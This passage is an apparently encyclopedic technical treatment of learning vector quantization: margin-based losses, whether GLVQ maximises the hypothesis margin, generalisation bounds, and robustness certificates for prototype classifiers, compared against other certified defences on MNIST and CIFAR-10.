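w⁺ ← w⁺ − γ L′(θ) · (x − w⁺) / (2d⁺)

w⁻ ← w⁻ + γ L′(θ) · (x − w⁻) / (2d⁻),

where γ is the learning rate. For a loss that falls as the margin grows, L′ is negative, so the step pulls w⁺ towards x and pushes w⁻ away. (The pseudocode in the paper has the opposite sign, which would increase the loss, but the rules that follow from it there have the correct one.)

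The choice of L determines which examples move the prototypes. In the table, β > 0 is a scaling factor.

| Loss | L(θ) | Examples that move prototypes | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − βθ) | Those with θ below 1/β | LVQ1 |
| Broken linear | min(2, max(0, 1 − βθ)) | Those with θ between −1/β and 1/β | LVQ2.1 |
| Exponential | e^(−βθ) | All, especially misclassified ones | AdaBoost |

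LVQ1 updates on every example, so recovering it requires a β small enough that no margin reaches 1/β. The paper specifies a large β, but that would exclude from the updates any example with more than a small positive margin.

LVQ1 differs from the descent step in two other ways. It moves only the nearest prototype, while the descent step moves two. Its steps are proportional to the distance from the example, while the descent steps have length γβ/2 at any distance. Crammer and colleagues mention the second difference and call it a minor matter of normalisation.

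Step lengths affect stability. Descent on the margin moves the nearest correct prototype toward the sample exactly as far as it moves the nearest wrong prototype away. This is the case k = 1 in Sato and Yamada's family of rules, and it fails their convergence condition.

In LVQ2.1, the broken linear loss serves the same purpose as Kohonen's window. Its slope is zero for examples classified correctly or incorrectly by a large margin, so those examples don't move the prototypes. But the loss selects examples by the difference between the two distances, while Kohonen's window uses their ratio. An example with d⁺ = 1 and d⁻ = 3 and another with d⁺ = 10 and d⁻ = 12 both have a margin of 1, so the loss treats them alike. Their ratios d⁺/d⁻ are 0.33 and 0.83, so a window with a threshold of 0.65 admits only the second.

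The experimental support is limited. Crammer and colleagues ran OLVQ1, a version of LVQ1 with a separate learning rate for each prototype, on 800 artificial points in three classes. The total hinge loss fell by less than 2% over 20,000 iterations, judging by the scale of their plot. The derivation explains why Kohonen's rules tend to enlarge margins, but it doesn't show that LVQ1 and LVQ2.1, as Kohonen defined them, minimise these losses.

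Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero shows that each of the best prototypes is a weighted combination of the training examples for which it serves as w⁺ or w⁻, with positive weights where it is w⁺ and negative weights where it is w⁻. Examples where the loss is flat have no weight. Crammer and colleagues compare the remaining examples to support vectors, the training examples that alone determine the boundary of a support vector machine.

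### Does GLVQ maximise the hypothesis margin?

Many papers say that GLVQ maximises the hypothesis margin. Nova and Estévez call it a margin optimisation algorithm because its cost contains d⁺ − d⁻. *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization for Classification in Randomized Neural Networks* (2021) states that the cost function "maximizes the hypothesis margin", and Khan and colleagues say that GLVQ does so automatically. Saralajew and colleagues, more cautiously, note that the division in μ changes the trade-off between large and small margins, but maintain that GLVQ still maximises a margin.

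In the worked example, a single GLVQ step raises the margin from about 0.54 to about 0.79, which fits the claim. The step moves w⁺ closer to x and w⁻ farther away, and both changes increase (d⁻ − d⁺)/2. A GLVQ step therefore always increases the margin of the example that triggered it, unless the learning rate is so large that w⁺ overshoots. It may still reduce the margins of other examples.

The cost, however, does not rank prototype positions by margin. With unsquared distances,

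μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻) = −2θ / (d⁺ + d⁻).

So μ is the margin relative to the distances, with its sign reversed. Squaring the distances changes its values, but both versions depend only on the ratio d⁺/d⁻ and fall as it falls. The pairs (d⁺, d⁻) = (1, 3) and (10, 12) both have a margin of 1, but with squared distances μ is −0.80 for the first and −0.18 for the second. The pair (1, 2) has a smaller margin of 0.5, but its μ of −0.60 is far better than that of (10, 12).

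Rescaling all data and prototypes together changes every margin but not μ. The data don't change scale during training, so this alone would be harmless, but the two objectives also rank prototype positions differently on a fixed dataset.

Suppose class A has examples at (1, 3) and (1, −3), and class B has examples at (3, 3) and (3, −3). Each class has one prototype on the horizontal axis, and both prototypes are the same distance from (2, 0). Changing this distance leaves the border at the vertical line through 2, so every input keeps its label and each example keeps a sample margin of 1. For any given distance, all four examples have the same hypothesis margin and the same μ by symmetry, with μ computed here from squared distances.

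| Prototype of A | Prototype of B | Hypothesis margin | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| (−1.16, 0) | (5.16, 0) | 0.72 | −0.32 |
| (−8, 0) | (12, 0) | 0.96 | −0.18 |
| (−98, 0) | (102, 0) | 1.00 | −0.02 |

The hypothesis margin grows as the prototypes move apart and approaches but never reaches the sample margin of 1. The GLVQ cost is lowest in the third row, where the hypothesis margin is 0.72, and rises after that. The first and fourth rows have the same cost, although the margin is three times as large in the fourth. The four margins in each row are equal, so maximising the smallest margin, as a basic support vector machine does, is the same as maximising the average. The cost also has its minimum at the same place for any increasing f.

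Literally maximising the hypothesis margin in this case would send the prototypes to infinity without moving the border or correcting any labels. Sato and Yamada set out to prevent this divergence.

A weaker form of the claim does hold: GLVQ trains for a large margin relative to the distances from the example to the two prototypes. This also sets a minimum for the margin itself. The sum d⁺ + d⁻ is at least the distance between the prototypes, so for a correctly classified example and unsquared μ,

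θ ≥ −μ · ‖w⁺ − w⁻‖ / 2.

Half the distance between the prototypes is also the largest possible margin. An example with μ = −0.5 therefore has a margin of at least half this maximum. Lowering μ raises the guaranteed fraction, but the margin may still shrink if the prototypes move closer together.

Voráček and Hein point out that, because of the division, the same μ corresponds to different margins at different distances, so the GLVQ loss doesn't determine the share of examples with a margin above some fixed size. The two can still improve together in practice: when Saralajew and colleagues trained a GLVQ model on MNIST, the share of test images classified correctly with a margin of at least 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm rose as the GLVQ loss fell.

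## Margin bounds on the error for unseen data

If most training examples have a large hypothesis margin, the prototypes could all shift a little without changing how those examples are classified. The prototypes' exact positions then matter less, so training is less able to fit chance patterns in the sample. Crammer and colleagues used this idea to derive an upper bound on the error rate for new inputs. For a data set of MNIST's size, the bound is above 20, so it doesn't usefully limit the error rate, which can't exceed 1.

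### The 2002 theorem

The theorem has these conditions:

- The m training examples and all new inputs come independently from the same source.
- Every input is a vector of n numbers with Euclidean length at most R.
- There are q classes with k prototypes each.
- The threshold θ lies between 0 and 1/2, and the user fixes it before seeing the data.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, every placement of the prototypes satisfies

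error ≤ α_θ + √( (8/m) · (D · log²(32m/θ²) + log(4/δ)) ),

where

D = min(n + 1, 64R²/θ²) · 2kq · log(ek²).

The first term, α_θ, is the share of training examples with a hypothesis margin below θ. Misclassified examples have negative margins, so α_θ includes them and is never below the training error.

The square-root term allows for the prototypes fitting the sample better than the distribution it came from. Because training uses the sample to place the prototypes, the guarantee has to hold for every possible placement at once. D serves as a VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the data halves the square-root term. Going from one prototype per class to ten multiplies the term by about 7.5.

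A larger θ can lower the square root but raises α_θ. To compare ten values of θ after training, users can apply the theorem to each with δ/10 in place of δ. For δ = 0.05, this raises log(4/δ) from 4.4 to 6.7, a negligible increase next to the other term.

### Why a margin limits the number of classifiers

We can derive a bound from the margin with a short argument. Suppose there are K prototypes in total, all of length at most R. At most (1 + 4R/θ)ⁿ balls of radius θ/2 are enough to cover the region where a prototype can lie. If we round each prototype to the centre of a ball that contains it, no prototype moves by more than θ/2, so no margin changes by more than θ/2.

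An input that the original classifier gets wrong has a margin of at most 0, so its margin under the rounded classifier is at most θ/2. A training example with a margin of at most θ/2 under the rounded classifier has a margin of at most θ under the original one. So we only need to compare, for each rounded classifier, the share of training examples whose margin is at most θ/2 with the same share in the distribution the data come from. There are only (1 + 4R/θ)ⁿᴷ rounded classifiers.

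For a single classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most e^(−2mε²) that the share measured on m examples falls short of the true share by more than ε. Adding this probability over all rounded classifiers and solving for ε gives

error ≤ α_θ + √( (nK ln(1 + 4R/θ) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

with α_θ now also counting margins of exactly θ. A larger margin permits coarser rounding, so fewer classifiers need counting. But n remains in the formula, because the number of balls grows exponentially with the dimension.

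Crammer and colleagues avoid this by counting how the classifiers can label a sample instead of where the prototypes can lie. Crammer and colleagues give the proof in the appendix of a longer version of their paper, for two classes with k prototypes each:

1. Each pair of prototypes with different labels has a midplane, and the k² midplanes together determine the label of every input. An example with a hypothesis margin of at least θ is at least θ away from every midplane between its nearest prototype and a prototype of the other class.
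2. Flat boundaries that keep a distance θ from points in a ball of radius R can label at most min(n + 1, R²/θ²) points in every possible way. Sauer's lemma converts this into a limit on how many different labellings k² such boundaries can produce on a larger sample.
3. A theorem by Alon, Ben-David and others converts the limit into a number of representative classifiers, such that every other classifier has nearly the same margins on the sample as one of them. This step uses the limit at a margin of θ/8, which produces the factor 64, and it also contributes the squared logarithm.
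4. The last step imagines a second sample of m examples. A classifier that does much worse at the source than on the first sample will probably also do worse on the second. But randomly swapping examples between the two samples doesn't change their distribution, and a large difference rarely survives such swaps. Adding the probabilities over the representatives gives the bound.

For two classes, the proof in the appendix gives a factor of 2k² log₂(ek²), but the theorem has 2kq log(ek²), which grows more slowly with k. *Classification based on prototypes with spheres of influence*, by Anthony and Ratsaby, gives a bound that grows as k√(log k), as the proof implies.

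The proof also shows that the hypothesis margin is a stand-in for distances to midplanes. In the earlier example with a fixed border, moving both prototypes outwards raised all four hypothesis margins from 0.30 to nearly 1. With θ = 0.49, this lowers α_θ from 1 to 0 and the bound by 100 percentage points, although the classifier is effectively unchanged.

### In what sense the dimension drops out

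Crammer and colleagues call their bound dimension-free, by analogy with support vector machines. However, the bound contains the minimum of n + 1 and 64R²/θ², so the dimension n drops out only when 64R²/θ² is smaller, that is, when R/θ is below √(n + 1)/8. Anthony and Ratsaby interpret the claim the same way in *Large width nearest prototype classification on general distance spaces*.

So the bound remains finite however many features the inputs have, provided R and θ stay fixed. But adding features usually increases the length of the input vectors. An image of n pixels with values between 0 and 1 can have length √n, so 64R²/θ² can grow as fast as n + 1.

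Crammer and colleagues concluded that kernels should work well with prototypes. A kernel computes distances as if the inputs had been mapped to a space with many more dimensions, possibly infinitely many. In preliminary experiments, a kernel version improved accuracy when there were few prototypes, but the ordinary version caught up when given more. They attribute this to the kernel's curved borders, which the ordinary version can approximate with many short flat pieces.

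### The value for MNIST

MNIST with one prototype per class has m = 60,000, n = 784, q = 10 and k = 1. An all-white image has length √784 = 28, so R = 28 is large enough. The calculation uses natural logarithms, δ = 0.05 and θ = 0.5. This value of θ is the limit of the permitted range and gives the tightest bound.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| n + 1 | 785 |
| 64R²/θ² | 200,704 |
| 2kq · log(ek²) | 20 |
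| D = 785 × 20 | 15,700 |
| log²(32m/θ²) = 15.85² | 251 |
| D · log²(32m/θ²) + log(4/δ) | 3.95 million |
| Square root of 8/60,000 times this | 22.9 |

Even if every training image had a margin above θ, the theorem would only guarantee an error rate below 2,290%. Without the square on the logarithm, the bound would be 580%. The proof counts pairs of prototypes from different classes, and ten prototypes of different classes form 45 pairs. Using this count raises the factor of 20 to about 624 and the bound to about 12,800%.

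The actual images are shorter than 28, but still too long for 64R²/θ² to fall below 785. For that, no image could be longer than 1.75, which is about the length of an image with three white pixels.

Better separated classes wouldn't be enough either. Two inputs of different classes that both have margins of at least θ are at least 2θ apart, so R is at least θ and 64R²/θ² is at least 64. With 60,000 examples, ten classes and at least 63 features, the square root is therefore always at least 6.5. For MNIST's dimensions, bringing the square root down to 1 would take about 66 million examples, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take nearly 10 billion.

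The rounding argument gives a better bound on the same data, √((7,840 × 5.42 + 3.0)/120,000) ≈ 0.59, although this bound depends on n. If every margin exceeded θ, it would guarantee an error rate of at most 59%, whereas random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time. The advantage is limited to small models. At θ = 0.5, the value passes 1 at 29 prototypes and reaches 11.9 for the 4,000 prototypes of Voráček and Hein's model, which had a measured error of 2.7%.

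### Bounds for a learned distance

Learning the distance together with the prototypes gives training more freedom to fit the sample. In the simplest case, each feature i has a relevance weight λᵢ, and the squared distance is

Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ)², with λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

A 2005 bound on the error for unseen data depends on the margin and not on the number of features. According to Anthony and Ratsaby, the bound grows with the square of the number of prototypes and is inversely proportional to the margin.

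Biehl, Hammer and Schneider (2006), in *Matrix Learning in Learning Vector Quantization*, extended the approach to generalised matrix LVQ (GMLVQ), whose squared distance is (x − w)ᵀΛ(x − w) for a learned matrix Λ. Three years later, Schneider, Biehl and Hammer, in *Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization*, presented the result for a matrix shared by all prototypes and for separate matrices. The derivation in the 2006 report has these conditions:

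- There are two classes and K prototypes in total.
- Inputs and prototypes have Euclidean length at most B.
- Each matrix is positive semidefinite, so no squared distance is negative, and its diagonal entries add up to 1.
- The margin is (d⁻)² − (d⁺)², the difference of the squared learned distances, and the user fixes a threshold ρ for it in advance.

In place of α_θ, the bound has an average penalty L over the training examples. A misclassified example contributes 1, a correct one with margin t below ρ contributes 1 − t/ρ, and one with a larger margin contributes nothing. With probability at least 1 − δ,

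error ≤ L + O( (K²B³/ρ + K²√ln(1/δ)/ρ + √ln(1/δ)) / √m ).

The O notation omits a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The formula also applies to relevance weights, which are the special case of a diagonal matrix.

The proof uses the Gaussian complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit noise. Each example gets a random Gaussian number, and the complexity is how closely the outputs of the best-fitting classifier match these numbers on average. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) proved error bounds in terms of this complexity in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. Biehl, Hammer and Schneider split the classifier into pairs of prototypes, which produces the factor K². For one pair, the difference of the squared distances is the sum of a linear and a quadratic function of the input. The linear part has a complexity of at most 4B(B + 1)(B + 2)/√m, which gives the B³,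 and the complexity of the quadratic part is of lower order.

The number of matrix entries doesn't appear in the bound, although a full matrix for MNIST images has 614,656 of them. The condition on the diagonal limits the complexity instead. Without it, multiplying the matrix by 100 would make every margin 100 times larger and shrink the bound without changing any predicted label.

Under this condition, the bound again depends on the dimension n if the distance is plain squared Euclidean. That distance must be divided by n to satisfy the condition, which shrinks all its margins by the same factor. The bound is favourable only if the learned matrix concentrates on a few directions that separate the classes well.

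With relevance weights, the squared distance is a weighted average of squared pixel differences, so no margin can exceed 1 if the pixel values and prototypes all lie between 0 and 1. For two MNIST digits with about 12,000 training images in total, one prototype per digit, B = 28 and ρ = 1, the first term is 4 × 28³/√12,000 ≈ 800 before multiplication by the hidden constant.

A user who wants to choose ρ after training can prepare a list of thresholds C/1, C/2, C/3 and so on, where C is an upper limit on the margins, and divide δ among them. Biehl, Hammer and Schneider show that the bound then holds for all the thresholds at once, with a slightly larger logarithm.

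They also tested whether the extra parameters caused overfitting. The data were small regions from outdoor photographs, described by 16 features and divided into seven classes, with 210 examples for training and 2,100 for testing. Each class had one prototype.

| Distance | Parameters of the distance | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (GLVQ) | 0 | 82.4% | 79.1% | 3.3 |
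| Relevance weights | 16 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 1.2 |
| Relevance weights for each prototype | 112 | 90.0% | 89.1% | 1.0 |
| One matrix | 136 | 91.9% | 87.9% | 4.0 |
| A matrix for each prototype | 952 | 96.2% | 94.3% | 1.9 |

The gap doesn't grow with the number of parameters, and the most flexible model has the best test accuracy. Biehl and colleagues see this as a sign of good generalisation, supported by the bound. The experiment fits the claim that parameter counts are a poor guide to overfitting. But with only 210 training examples, the training accuracies have standard errors of one to three points, so the differences between the gaps are mostly noise. The bound also covers only two classes, and with seven prototypes, K²/√m alone is already 3.4.

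### Bounds based on sample width

All these bounds assume that inputs are vectors. Anthony and Ratsaby wanted a bound for objects such as DNA sequences or graphs, where a program can compute a distance between any two objects but the distances may violate the triangle inequality. Their space is a finite set of N objects, with distances scaled so that the largest is 1. There are two classes, and any K objects can serve as prototypes.

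They call d⁻ − d⁺ the width of a correctly classified example. It is twice the hypothesis margin in ordinary space, but without the triangle inequality it no longer measures how far anything can move. Their theorem has the familiar form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most the share of training examples with width up to γ, plus

√( (32/m) · ( (K²w/4) ln(2em/w) + K ln 2 + ½ ln(2K/π) + ln(8(C + 1)/(γδ)) ) ).

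The quantity w measures the complexity of the space at width γ. Each pair of objects defines the set of all objects that are closer to the first than to the second by more than γ. The fewer different sets the pairs can define, the smaller w is. As γ grows, w never increases, because differences in distance smaller than γ no longer count. C is the sum of the distinct positive values of the differences in distance. The user can compute both w and C from the table of distances and may choose γ after training.

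The weakness of this bound is that a finite space also allows direct counting. There are at most (2N)ᴷ ways to choose and label K prototypes, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

error ≤ training error + √( (K ln(2N) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

Suppose the space consists of MNIST's 70,000 images (N = 70,000) and the task is to separate even digits from odd ones, using ten prototypes (K = 10) and 60,000 training examples (m = 60,000). Direct counting adds 0.03 to the training error. The width bound adds at least 0.42, even with w = 1, the smallest value w can take at any γ that some width could exceed. The width bound can be smaller than the direct-counting bound only if N is greater than (2em)¹⁶ᴷ/2, and nobody could compute the table of distances for a space that large. The contribution is therefore mainly theoretical, in showing that margin arguments don't need the triangle inequality.

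Anthony and Ratsaby's paper on spheres of influence bounds the error of a different classifier, in which each prototype has a sphere that reaches to the nearest prototype of the other class. Every sphere that contains an input votes on its class, and the vote has more weight the closer the input is to the sphere's centre. The bound is three times the share of training examples with a small margin, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. The number of prototypes enters this term directly only through a logarithm.

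In exchange, the term contains the number of small balls needed to cover the whole input space. With two prototypes, a margin of 0.5, 60,000 examples and inputs that fill a Euclidean ball of diameter 1, the covering balls can have a radius of at most 0.025. Covering the space then takes at least 400 balls in the plane and at least 8,000 in three dimensions, where the term is already about 2.9. This approach suits spaces with very few dimensions, or data concentrated in a small part of a larger space.

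### Error under perturbation

With one change, the rounding argument also covers perturbed inputs, which the bounds so far do not. The adversarial error is the probability that a new input is misclassified or can be made so by a perturbation of Euclidean size up to ε. Because the hypothesis margin never exceeds the sample margin, this is possible only for inputs with a hypothesis margin of ε or less, so the probability of such a margin is an upper limit on the adversarial error.

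Rounding the prototypes changes this margin by at most θ/2, as before. The same steps then give

adversarial error ≤ α_(ε+θ) + √( (nK ln(1 + 4R/θ) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

where α_(ε+θ) is the share of training examples with a margin of at most ε + θ. The square root hasn't changed, so protection against perturbations costs nothing in complexity. The whole cost is in the first term, since fewer training examples have a margin above ε + θ than above θ.

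For MNIST with one prototype per class, the square root is still 0.59. The first term may also be too high, because an input can have a small hypothesis margin and still be far from the decision boundary.

The argument fails for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Each training example is its own prototype, so d⁺ is zero and the margin is half the distance to the nearest example of another class. This can make α_(ε+θ) zero even if the classifier does badly on new data. Because K equals m, the square root no longer shrinks as the sample grows, and on MNIST it stays at about 46.

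### What such bounds are useful for

According to the bounds, a classifier is better protected from overfitting when it has many training examples, few prototypes and margins that are large compared with the spread of the data. If two sets of prototypes make equally few training errors, the bounds favour the set with larger margins. They also explain why a model with a large matrix can generalise from a few hundred examples, which its number of parameters would not suggest.

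Ranking methods by their bounds is much less safe, because a high upper limit on the error doesn't imply a high error. Crammer and colleagues inferred from the bounds that a classifier with a few prototypes should often be more accurate than the nearest-neighbour classifier, and they mention a simple experiment that supported this. In the MNIST results given earlier, the nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate than one prototype model but less accurate than another.

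The bounds are loose partly because they have to hold for every source of data and every placement of the prototypes, including placements that no training rule would produce. In their exact analysis of LVQ training, Biehl and colleagues could calculate the typical error itself, but only because they assumed a specific data source. For data from an unknown source, a held-out test set is far more informative about the error rate than these bounds.

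## The hypothesis margin as a robustness certificate

Crammer and colleagues used the hypothesis margin to bound an average error rate. For each correctly classified input, the margin also guarantees that no perturbation smaller than (d⁻ − d⁺)/2 can change the label. Saralajew and colleagues proved this in 2020 for every distance that comes from a seminorm, and tested how much robustness the guarantee certifies in practice.

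### The proof

The hypothesis margin is defined by moving the prototypes, but the certificate has a shorter proof that moves only the input. Let δ be a perturbation of length at most r. By the triangle inequality, every prototype w satisfies

d(x, w) − r ≤ d(x + δ, w) ≤ d(x, w) + r.

After the perturbation, the nearest prototype of the right class is therefore at most d⁺ + r away, and every prototype of another class is at least d⁻ − r away. The label stays the same as long as d⁺ + r < d⁻ − r, which is the condition

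2r < d⁻ − d⁺.

A different prototype of the correct class may become the nearest one, but that doesn't change the label. When r = (d⁻ − d⁺)/2, two classes can tie, so the guarantee covers only smaller perturbations.

In the running example, with w⁺ = (0, 0), w⁻ = (4, 0) and x = (1, 3), moving x by less than 0.54 in any direction cannot change its label. The decision border is 1 away from x, so the certificate is correct but conservative. A program may train with squared distances, but it has to take square roots before computing the certificate.

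### Seminorms and more general distances

The proof measures the perturbation with the same distance the classifier uses. With the seminorm ‖(a, b)‖ = |a|, for instance, a certified radius of 1 allows any change to the second coordinate, which the classifier ignores.

Saralajew and colleagues gave a longer derivation of the certificate, using the formula for the hypothesis margin. That formula requires a vector's length to scale with the vector, so their theorem covers seminorms on vector spaces.

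Voráček and Hein noticed that the radius itself doesn't need this property. Their proof is essentially the one above, but the inputs needn't be vectors. It works for any semi-metric, by which they mean a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality.

The edit distance between two strings, for example, is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and it obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose a DNA sequence is 4 edits from the nearest prototype of its own class and 11 from the nearest prototype of any other. Half the difference is 3.5, so 3 or fewer edits cannot change its label. In such a space, (d⁻ − d⁺)/2 is still a valid radius for the input, but the prototypes may be able to move farther than that without changing the label, because there may be no objects at the worst-case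 positions. Voráček and Hein needed this generality because they used a neural network to compute the distance between photographs.

### Subspaces as prototypes

A handwritten 7 can lean to either side or have thicker strokes and still be a 7. These variations form a curved surface in the space of images, which a single point represents poorly. Generalised tangent LVQ (GTLVQ) approximates such surfaces with flat ones by making each prototype an affine subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set that need not pass through the origin. The subspace contains every point t + Bθ, where t is a fixed point, the m columns of the matrix B are perpendicular unit vectors, and θ is any list of m numbers. Training adjusts t and B.

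The distance d from x to the subspace is the Euclidean distance from x to the closest point of the subspace, p = t + BBᵀ(x − t). The certificate carries over because this distance also changes by at most r when the input moves by r. The perturbed input is at most d + r from p, and therefore at most d + r from the subspace. Swapping the original and perturbed inputs in this argument gives the lower bound d − r. The rest of the proof is unchanged. Saralajew and colleagues describe GTLVQ as a classifier with infinitely many prototypes, all of which the certificate takes into account at once.

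Using subspaces as prototypes can also enlarge the radius. If class A has the prototype (0, 0) and class B has (0, 4), the input (50, 1) is about 50.01 from the first and 50.09 from the second, so the radius is only 0.04. If the prototypes are instead the horizontal lines through those points, the border stays halfway between the lines, but the distances fall to 1 and 3, and the radius rises to 1, the exact distance to the border. The radius is smaller with point prototypes because most of each distance is horizontal, and horizontal position doesn't affect which prototype is closer.

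### From single radii to certified accuracy

To obtain the certified robust accuracy at a perturbation size ε, a program goes through the labelled test inputs. For each one, it

1. finds d⁺ and d⁻, as it must to classify the input;
2. subtracts d⁺ from d⁻ and halves the result;
3. counts the input if the result is greater than ε.

The count divided by the number of test inputs is the certified robust accuracy. Misclassified inputs need no special treatment because their difference is negative. With four test inputs and ε = 0.5, the calculation looks like this:

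| d⁺ | d⁻ | (d⁻ − d⁺)/2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 4.24 | 0.54 | Certified |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | Certified |
| 2.00 | 2.60 | 0.30 | Correct but not certified |
| 5.00 | 4.00 | −0.50 | Misclassified |

The clean accuracy is 75% and the certified robust accuracy is 50%.

The distances don't depend on ε, so one pass over the data gives the certified accuracy for every ε. For example, Saralajew and colleagues' ℓ∞-norm model for MNIST has a certified accuracy of 93.3% at ε = 0.1, 88.5% at 0.2 and 79.4% at 0.3. A developer can also record certified accuracy after each round of training with almost no extra computation.

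For a new input whose true class is unknown, the classifier finds the nearest prototype and the nearest one with a different label. Half the difference between the input's distances to these two prototypes is a radius within which the predicted label can't change, whether or not it is correct.

### Sampling error

Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error of a certified accuracy. For a classifier that was fixed before anyone looked at the m test inputs, the probability that the observed share differs from the true share by t or more is at most 2e^(−2mt²). Setting this to 5% with m = 10,000 gives

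t = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136,

or about ±1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. For the certified accuracy of 79.4%, the interval runs from 78.1% to 80.8%. The usual normal approximation gives a narrower interval of ±0.8 points at this share, but Hoeffding's inequality holds for any share and any sample size.

This gives a far stronger guarantee on error under perturbation than the training-set bounds can. For one prototype per class on MNIST, the rounding argument added 0.59 to the share of training examples with small margins. The test images did not influence where the prototypes were placed, so Hoeffding's inequality has to cover only one classifier.

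That advantage shrinks if one also uses the test images to choose the model. Picking the best of nine models by certified accuracy on the same 10,000 images would widen the interval to ±1.7 points. On small datasets, the interval is wide even without this selection, at ±11.6 points for 137 test inputs.

The interval also assumes that the unperturbed inputs come from the same source as the test set. It still holds if an attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the image, because a certified image withstands every perturbation within the certified radius. But an attacker who chooses the images, for example by submitting only badly written digits, can lower the share that the classifier certifies, although each radius remains valid.

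### The 2020 experiments

Saralajew and colleagues trained GLVQ, GTLVQ and robust soft LVQ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The prototypes of GLVQ and robust soft LVQ started at the centres of clusters within each class. GTLVQ started with such centres and the directions in which the nearby training images varied most. The researchers randomly shifted the training images by up to 2 pixels and rotated them by up to 15 degrees, but added no adversarial perturbations.

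The experiments covered GLVQ and robust soft LVQ with 1 to 256 prototypes per class, doubling the number each time. The selected GLVQ model had the highest certified accuracy, and the selected robust soft LVQ model had the highest clean accuracy. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the attack was projected gradient descent with 200 steps from each of three random starting points. For ℓ2, it was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

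They took the results for other methods from the published literature. Four of these methods dealt with ℓ∞ perturbations:

- Convex outer polytopes (CAP) enclose all the outputs that a perturbed input can produce in a neural network within a simpler region, and check that region.
- Interval bound propagation passes a lower and an upper limit for every pixel through the network, layer by layer.
- ReLU stability training produces networks whose units rarely switch on or off under small perturbations, which speeds up exact verification.
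- Robust trees are ensembles of decision trees trained to withstand perturbations.

The table converts the published error rates to accuracies in per cent. A dash means that there is no figure.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ size | Method | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | GLVQ | 96.3 | 83.6 | 79.4 |
| | Robust soft LVQ | 98.3 | 0.0 | – |
| | Robust trees | 97.3 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
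| | CAP | 85.1 | – | 56.9 |
| | ReLU stability | 97.3 | 92.1 | 80.7 |
| | Interval bounds | 98.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | GLVQ | 40.7 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| | Robust soft LVQ | 45.3 | 1.0 | – |
| | Robust trees | 41.5 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| | CAP | 28.7 | – | 21.8 |
| | ReLU stability | 40.5 | 26.8 | 20.3 |
| | Interval bounds | 49.5 | 34.8 | 32.0 |

On MNIST, GLVQ does much better than CAP, and its result is within sampling error of ReLU stability training's. Training with interval bounds certifies about 12 percentage points more than GLVQ on both datasets and also gives higher clean accuracy.

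GLVQ does relatively better at large perturbations. At ℓ∞ size 0.1 on MNIST, its certified accuracy is 93.3%, compared with 96.3% for CAP and 97.8% for interval bounds. This gap may be partly because several of the networks were trained for one particular perturbation size, whereas the same GLVQ model was evaluated at all sizes. The nearest-neighbour classifier has a robust accuracy of only 72.9% at size 0.1, although its clean accuracy is slightly higher than GLVQ's.

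The ℓ2 comparison adds two methods that rely on random sampling. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. The size of the majority determines the radius. Stability training with noise also certifies by sampling, using a network trained on noisy images. The last column gives the number of forward passes, or runs of the model, needed to certify one input.

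| Dataset and ℓ2 size | Method | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | GLVQ | 95.8 | 67.6 | 34.4 | 1 |
| | GTLVQ | 97.1 | 74.1 | 44.7 | 1 |
| | Robust soft LVQ | 98.3 | 15.7 | – | – |
| | CAP | 88.1 | – | 44.5 | ≥ 749 |
| | Stability training | 98.9 | about 90 | 69.0 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GLVQ | 48.6 | 41.6 | 38.1 | 1 |
| | GTLVQ | 59.5 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 1 |
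| | Robust soft LVQ | 45.3 | 24.7 | – | – |
| | CAP | 61.2 | – | 52.0 | ≥ 3,073 |
| | Stability training | 80.5 | about 70 | 65.6 | 100 |
| | Randomised smoothing | about 82 | – | about 73 | 100,100 |

GTLVQ beats GLVQ on every measure with fewer parameters. Its MNIST model has 10 subspaces of dimension 12 per class, or about 1.0 million parameters, while GLVQ has 256 prototype points per class, or 2.0 million parameters. The comparison isn't quite even, because this GTLVQ model was trained with a loss aimed at ε = 1.58. GTLVQ certifies as many MNIST images as CAP, and its accuracy on clean images is 9 percentage points higher. On CIFAR-10, all the networks do much better than GTLVQ.

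The advantage of the prototype models is speed. Randomised smoothing took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, and GLVQ certified the whole test set in that time. The number of passes understates the difference, because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, while GLVQ uses each prototype value once. Saralajew and colleagues say that the certificate takes constant time, but this refers only to the step after classification. Finding d⁺ and d⁻ takes longer with more prototypes.

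### Robust soft LVQ as a test of the theory

Robust soft LVQ adds up the probabilities of all the prototypes in a class, so the nearest prototype doesn't always decide the label and the theorem doesn't apply. Its training loss isn't based on a difference of distances either. Saralajew and colleagues included it to see what happens when these conditions fail, and they attribute its poor robustness to its training loss.

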